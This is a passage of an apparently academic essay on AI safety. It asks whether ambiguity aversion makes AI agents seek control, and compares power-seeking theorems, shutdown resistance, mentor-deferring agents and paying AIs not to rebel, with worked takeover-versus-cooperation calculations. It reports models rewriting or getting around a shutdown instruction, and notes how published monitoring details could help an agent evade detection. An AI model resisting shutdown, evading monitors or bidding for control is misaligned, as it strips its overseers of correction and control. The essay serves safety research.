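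One remedy is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own earlier changes. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommenders trained to do well over a long period have a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. It proposes predicting how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone deploys it, so that developers could penalize changes beyond a range they consider safe.

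### Wanting control for other reasons

An ambiguity-neutral agent may want control because it needs resources, wants to keep its options open, has limited computation or is risk-averse. Much of the debate in AI safety has been about resources and options. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems meant to show why agents with many different goals would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains the theorems and argues that they don't support the fears people base on them.

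In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves between a limited number of states, each of which gives it a reward. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ *V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V**(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from there on, and γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. E is the average over the rewards that the states might have. The first factor turns a total into something like an average per step.

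For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the agent can never leave a shutdown state, its power there is 1/2, the average reward. If it enters a room where it can settle permanently in the better of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer under most reward functions. By "most" they mean that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many arrangements favor the state with more options as favor the one with fewer. They infer that many agents would resist shutdown, and conjecture that these agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

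The value of options in these theorems is an ordinary average, so ambiguity aversion has no role in them. An agent that seeks power for the reason Turner and colleagues give may be ambiguity neutral.

Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown isn't the same as trying to disempower humanity. Money would help almost anyone, but few people would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. The theorems also leave out how likely training is to produce each arrangement of rewards. Thorstad illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the agent spends its time there counting sheep, it can count them in many ways, which gives it many options. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems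 absurd because the states there are all much alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent wants.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs. For example, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does during a task. Thorstad's criticism of the theorems doesn't depend on this evidence.

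An agent can favor acts with predictable outcomes even if its goal is chosen at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose value for each possible world is drawn at random from a bell curve. An act that is certain to lead to one world has that world's value, which could be very high or very low. The value of an act that could lead to several worlds is an average, which is less likely to be extreme. So when there are three or more acts, the best one is more likely to be one that leaves little to chance.

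Suppose one act is certain to lead to one world, a second is equally likely to lead to either of two others, and a third is equally likely to lead to any of four more. The agent would choose these acts about 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time, respectively, which matches the percentages in Gallow's own illustration. The leaning toward more predictable acts is modest, and it disappears when there are only two acts.

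Gallow doubts that this would lead an agent to eliminate humanity, partly because the result could depend on how people responded. The agent also leans toward acts that give it more choices later, which isn't the same as protecting itself. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its goals are chosen at random, it will usually play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing.

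Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. The paper argues that power is useful for many goals, but that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, if one option lets an agent reach outcomes A and B and another lets it reach C and D, neither obviously gives it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome, including nearly all those its other options offer, so almost any goal would favor taking it.

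Seeking information can also look like an attempt to remove ambiguity. Suppose an agent tries to find out how testers will score its work. An ambiguity-neutral agent that maximizes its reward could do the same, because knowing this would help it score higher.

### What ambiguity aversion adds

An ambiguity-averse agent will give up some payoff to fix a probability, even if fixing it doesn't improve its average payoff. The table shows how much different agents would gain from changing the unknown urn in the standard bet. The gain is the increase in the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the bet. The bet always wins on red, and the agent can't change it. In the last column, the agent bets twice on the same urn.

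| Agent | Fill the urn with red balls | Refill it half red, half black | The same refill, two bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral toward risk and ambiguity | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Square-root utility, ambiguity neutral | 75 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Smooth, square-root φ | 52.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Maxmin | 70 | 20 | 40 |

Every agent wants to fill the urn with red balls, and the agent that gains most from doing so is ambiguity neutral. Valuing a refill of half red balls before a single bet is the only behavior that distinguishes ambiguity-averse agents from the others. With two bets, risk aversion alone is enough to make an agent value this refill, so risk aversion would be hard to rule out as the explanation in an agent that acts repeatedly in the same environment.

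An agent might need a human dispatcher to approve its deliveries without knowing whether the dispatcher approves 30 or 70 percent of requests. If it wants its deliveries approved, it has a reason to bypass the dispatcher even if it isn't averse to ambiguity. Replacing the dispatcher with a coin toss, however, would be a sign of ambiguity aversion, because it makes approval no more likely on average. Real attempts at control will rarely be this easy to interpret, because they usually both raise the agent's chances of success and reduce its uncertainty about them.

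In the table, an ambiguity-neutral agent would gain 50 from filling the urn with red balls. Ambiguity aversion adds 2.1 to that gain for the smooth agent and 20 for the maxmin agent. Thorstad's question about how *far* an agent would go applies here too, because mild ambiguity aversion won't make an agent choose a form of control whose downsides far outweigh its ordinary benefits. As with self-protection, how much ambiguity aversion adds also depends on whether control helps in the worst scenarios the agent considers.

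An agent that can adapt has a reason to leave the urn alone. Suppose it makes two bets, choosing a color each time, and sees the first ball before it bets again. With the unknown urn, the second ball has a 0.58 chance of matching the first. A neutral agent therefore expects 50 from the first bet and 58 from the second, or 108, compared with 100 if the urn is refilled half-and-half. It would pay up to 8 to prevent the refill, and the smooth agent would pay about 7. The maxmin agent values the first bet at 30, so the two bets are worth 88 to it and it would still pay 12 to have the urn refilled. But if it can toss a coin to choose its first color, the bets are worth 108 to it too, and it will pay to keep the urn as it is.

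## When the attempt at control is the more ambiguous option

An agent that refills an urn knows exactly what it will get, but real attempts at control can fail, and an agent that has never made one may have little idea of its chances of success. An ambiguity-averse agent dislikes unknown odds from any source, so it may dislike attempting control even more than the uncertainty it wants to escape.

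### Two mirrored cases

Suppose an agent wants a prize worth 100 and can either cooperate with people or make a bid for control. Cooperation is worth a known 40. The bid's probability of success is either 0.3 or 0.7, and failure is worth nothing. An ambiguity-neutral agent that considers the two probabilities equally likely values the bid at 50 and makes it. A maxmin agent, which goes by the worst case, values the bid at 30 and cooperates.

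Cooperation could instead be the ambiguous option. Suppose it has a chance of either 0.2 or 0.6 of bringing a prize worth 100, perhaps because the agent doesn't know whether people will keep their word, while a bid for control has a known 0.3 chance of success. A neutral agent values cooperation at 40 and the bid at 30, so it cooperates. A maxmin agent values cooperation at only 20, so it bids for control.

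Ambiguity aversion prevents a bid for control when the bid is the ambiguous option, and causes one when cooperation is ambiguous. Mild aversion has neither effect here. The smooth agent with a square-root φ values the ambiguous bid at 47.9 and ambiguous cooperation at 37.3, so it makes the same choices as the neutral agent.

The third premise therefore holds only when control is the less ambiguous option, which may be unusual. An agent at work has some record of how people treat it, but there is no record of AIs seizing data centers. Control could still be less ambiguous in some cases. An agent that could rehearse an attack many times on a copy of the software could know its odds of success quite well, while knowing much less about how a new manager would treat it.

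Both options may also depend on the same unknown, such as how competent the agent's operators are. If they are competent, cooperation delivers the prize with a probability of 0.6 and a bid succeeds with a probability of 0.3. If they are careless, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. The neutral agent values cooperation at 40 and the bid at 50, and the maxmin agent values them at 20 and 30, so both prefer the bid. But the maxmin agent can do better by tossing a coin to decide, which is worth 45 with either kind of operator. Ambiguity aversion then halves the probability of a bid, from 1 to 0.5.

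The agent could instead be uncertain about its own skill, which helps it whether it cooperates or bids for control. If cooperation has a 0.3 chance of success when skill is low and 0.7 when it is high, and a bid for control is always 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, then cooperation is better at either skill level and ambiguity aversion has no effect on the choice.

### Keeping the status quo

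In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule for agents that hold several priors and can't always rank their options. Such an agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior, as *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains. Without such a rule, an agent that can't rank some options could make a series of choices that contradict each other.

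In both of the mirrored cases, a Bewley agent cooperates if cooperation is the status quo and keeps control if it already has control.

The rule also undermines the premise that ambiguity-averse agents will pay to remove ambiguity. In the standard bet, a Bewley agent that holds a ticket for the unknown urn would pay nothing to swap it for the known one or to have the unknown urn refilled half and half, because the unknown urn is better if its chance of red is 0.7. But the agent would pay up to 30 to fill the urn entirely with red balls, since doing so adds at least 30 to the value of the bet under every prior. Inertia therefore protects people only from bids for control that could turn out worse for the agent than cooperating.

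A designer who relied on this rule would have to decide what counts as the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, describe it as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. They found that people stick with it disproportionately, even when choosing health plans. Gilboa and Wang (2017) give the example of Mary, who goes to work one morning although she could have quit. Most people wouldn't say she had made a decision.

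For an AI agent, doing nothing can conflict with keeping to a previous decision. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop in the middle of a task. Stopping is certain to be worth 40 to the agent, while continuing is worth either 30 or 70. A Bewley agent continues if its status quo is the task, but stops if its status quo is to follow the operator's latest instruction.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by other researchers in which language models learned that they would shut down when they began their next task. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction so that they could finish their tasks. This isn't evidence that the models follow Bewley's rule, because they may have given priority to the task.

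An agent could also treat the present state of its *environment* as the status quo. It might then have to stop people from changing that state, so a rule meant to make the agent passive would give it a reason to seek control.

### A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

Designers can avoid some of this trouble by giving the agent someone to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a mentor, which could be a person or a policy that people know to be safe. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, which predict observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

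1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than a fixed share β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.
3. It draws a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's figure beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero.

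In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / *w*,

where *w* is the initial probability of one particular world-model. That model matches the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

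Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays among those the agent consults, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. For example, if nobody has ever disabled the agent's monitor, the agent's pessimism about new events means it sees no use in disabling the monitor, whatever its goal.

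The theorem assumes that the agent's collections include the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy, that every real reward is above some positive minimum, and that the world-models have enough computation to recognize the event. People also have to trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A limit of 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model has a higher probability by the time the agent takes over. They acknowledge that the calculations are intractable unless the collection of models is very simple.

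Protection against an event also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor switches the monitor off for repairs, switching it off has a precedent. Switching it off *without permission* would still be unprecedented, but the model that predicts a penalty for this narrower event may have a lower initial probability, in which case β would have to be higher.

An agent doesn't need to be ambiguity averse to defer to people. Suppose an action would be worth either 40 or −20 to someone, and an ambiguity-neutral robot considers these equally likely. Acting is worth 10 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 20 on average if they always judge correctly, and is better than acting as long as they are wrong less than a third of the time. A robot that was certain the action was worth 40 would gain nothing by letting the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes,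 a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want.

### Paying AIs not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought published in June 2026, recommends risk aversion, a different kind of caution. It considers AIs that end up with goals their developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. Such an AI may have nothing to lose by rebelling, since people would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its goal openly. The authors suggest paying it for its work so that it has something to lose.

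If the AI is neutral toward risk and thinks a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success, it would want more than half the universe's resources. The authors therefore propose training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In their main example, the utility of a wealth of *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

which never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose this AI gives a takeover a 50 percent chance and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will honor a promise to pay it *x* dollars. A failed takeover or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

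0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

so an offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would need about $3.94 million.

No payment is large enough if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. The researchers proposing these deals accept that this would probably rule out deals with extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, which could reveal those AIs' real goals or help with safety research.

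An earlier version of the idea appears in Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which was based mostly on work by Carl Shulman and considered a confined AI deciding whether to attempt an escape. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* has a different aim and examines how to match an AI's attitude to risk with the user's.

In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, Ryan worried that risk aversion could make a scheming AI too cautious to accept any deal. Ryan also thought that a failed takeover attempt would alarm people more than an AI that had accepted a deal and revealed its goals. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly feared losing such "warning shots". Elliott Thornley, one of the authors, replied that anyone with access to an AI could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a certain charity, and see whether it did. This would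 provide evidence without risking a successful takeover.

Steven Byrnes raised the problem of work that people can't check, such as research on making more powerful AIs safe. If people pay an AI only when they accept its plan, the AI has a reason to write a plan that merely sounds good. Thornley proposes paying the AI for following instructions whether or not people adopt the plan, and adding a bonus once they can judge it properly.

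Another commenter argued that escape might eventually look safer to the AI, because the developer could always make a mistake or change its policy and so threaten the AI's wealth. Thornley replied that this kind of AI cares almost entirely about its next $400, which it would probably receive before anything went wrong, while a failed escape would put that money at risk immediately.

Thornley and Ryan agree that generalization is hard to argue about. Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In Thornley and Ryan's first experiments, the risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to extremely high stakes.

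### If the AI is averse to ambiguity

The AI in these calculations assigns a definite probability to everything, but a real AI considering rebellion probably couldn't. According to an appendix to the paper, an AI might be risk averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when considering rebellion, where they are unclear. One of the paper's training methods addresses this by tying payments to the reward an AI earns on ordinary tasks, where nobody has to state the odds. But this method still maximizes average reward, so it gives no reason to expect ambiguity aversion.

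Suppose an AI has the utility function from the essay and is also averse to ambiguity. The next table shows the smallest offer, in whole dollars, that would make it cooperate. The average chance is always 0.50 for a takeover and 0.51 for the payment.

| What is ambiguous | Neutral | Smooth, square-root φ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 394 | 394 | 394 |
| The takeover (0.3 or 0.7) | 394 | 281 | 89 |
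| The payment (0.31 or 0.71) | 394 | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |
| Both, independently | 394 | 385 | 344 |

Ambiguity about the takeover lowers the payment needed to buy an agent's cooperation, but if the agent is unsure how likely it is to be paid, a deal can become impossible. Even mild aversion prevents the deal, because the smooth agent treats a promise with a 0.31 or 0.71 chance of being kept like one with a known chance of about 0.49, just below the 0.50 for a takeover. A more trustworthy promise would restore the deal. The maxmin agent would accept $180 if the chance of payment were 0.6 or 0.9.

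The essay also considers an AI that wants control because it can't predict how people will affect its goal over the long run. An AI that cares about paperclips may be very uncertain how many people will make in the coming centuries, and a successful takeover would remove that uncertainty. In an example where a takeover yields 1,000 extra paperclips, this uncertainty raises the offer needed for cooperation only slightly, from 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18.

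That upper limit holds for any probability distribution over the long-run effects, so it also applies when those effects are ambiguous. If the payment exceeds the limit, cooperation is better under every prior, so both a maxmin agent and a Bewley agent would cooperate. However, the calculation assumes that the chances of payment and takeover are known, and that the long-run effects are as unpredictable after cooperation as after a failed rebellion.

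An AI may find it hard to judge whether a payment will arrive. Developers control nearly everything it sees, and they and their users often make fake offers. If the payment is due many years from now, society may have changed too much for anyone to honor it. Small payments help because developers can make them often. An AI that starts out treating every probability of payment as equally likely, and then receives 50 payments out of 50, would put the chance of the next one at about 0.98. But a record of paying a few cents a day is weaker evidence about a large bonus due in five years.

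Designers still have little reason to add ambiguity aversion deliberately. The authors expect an AI to keep their kind of risk aversion after reflecting on it, because it is consistent with expected utility theory. Ambiguity aversion conflicts with that theory, and it would make the AI more inclined to accept the deal only if the AI could predict people's behavior better than its own chances of taking over.

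### Making human responses predictable

People who deal with AI agents can reduce the danger by making their responses predictable. When an agent doesn't know how people will treat it, cooperation becomes the ambiguous option, and an ambiguity-averse agent may prefer to try to take control, even at worse average odds. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests measures such as honesty policies, a communication channel that developers never use for fake offers, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Developers could also publish the conditions under which they will retrain or shut down an agent, and say what will then happen to any money it has earned. An agent can test promises like these on small jobs and learn how people behave without controlling them.

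Predictable treatment doesn't deter an agent from bidding for control if the treatment is poor. If the bid has a known 0.3 chance of winning the prize and cooperating has a known 0.25 chance, neutral, maxmin and Bewley agents would all make the bid, because bidding is better under every prior. To deter it, people have to make cooperation worth more as well as more certain.

Some kinds of predictability would also help an agent that wanted control. If developers published exactly how their monitoring works, the agent could estimate its chance of evading detection. Developers could instead disclose what follows good behavior and keep their detection methods secret, but then the agent couldn't be sure that honest work wouldn't set off an alarm.

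Keeping the odds of a successful takeover unclear could backfire with an agent that has learned human habits. People often prefer ambiguous odds to known ones when a gain is unlikely. The students, for example, treated an ambiguous bet on one of ten colors like a known 0.26 chance of winning. An agent that treated an unclear one-in-ten chance of a successful takeover the same way would be more inclined to attempt it than an ambiguity-neutral agent.

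People also need to be able to change their minds about an agent. A promise never to modify it would make their behavior very predictable, but would prevent them from correcting a mistake. It is safer to commit to a procedure, such as continuing to pay what they owe after a shutdown, than to promise that no shutdown will happen.

None of this would deter an agent that was nearly certain to succeed. If the chance of taking control were somewhere between 0.9 and 1, even a maxmin agent would value the bid at 90 and choose it over a guaranteed 40 for cooperating.
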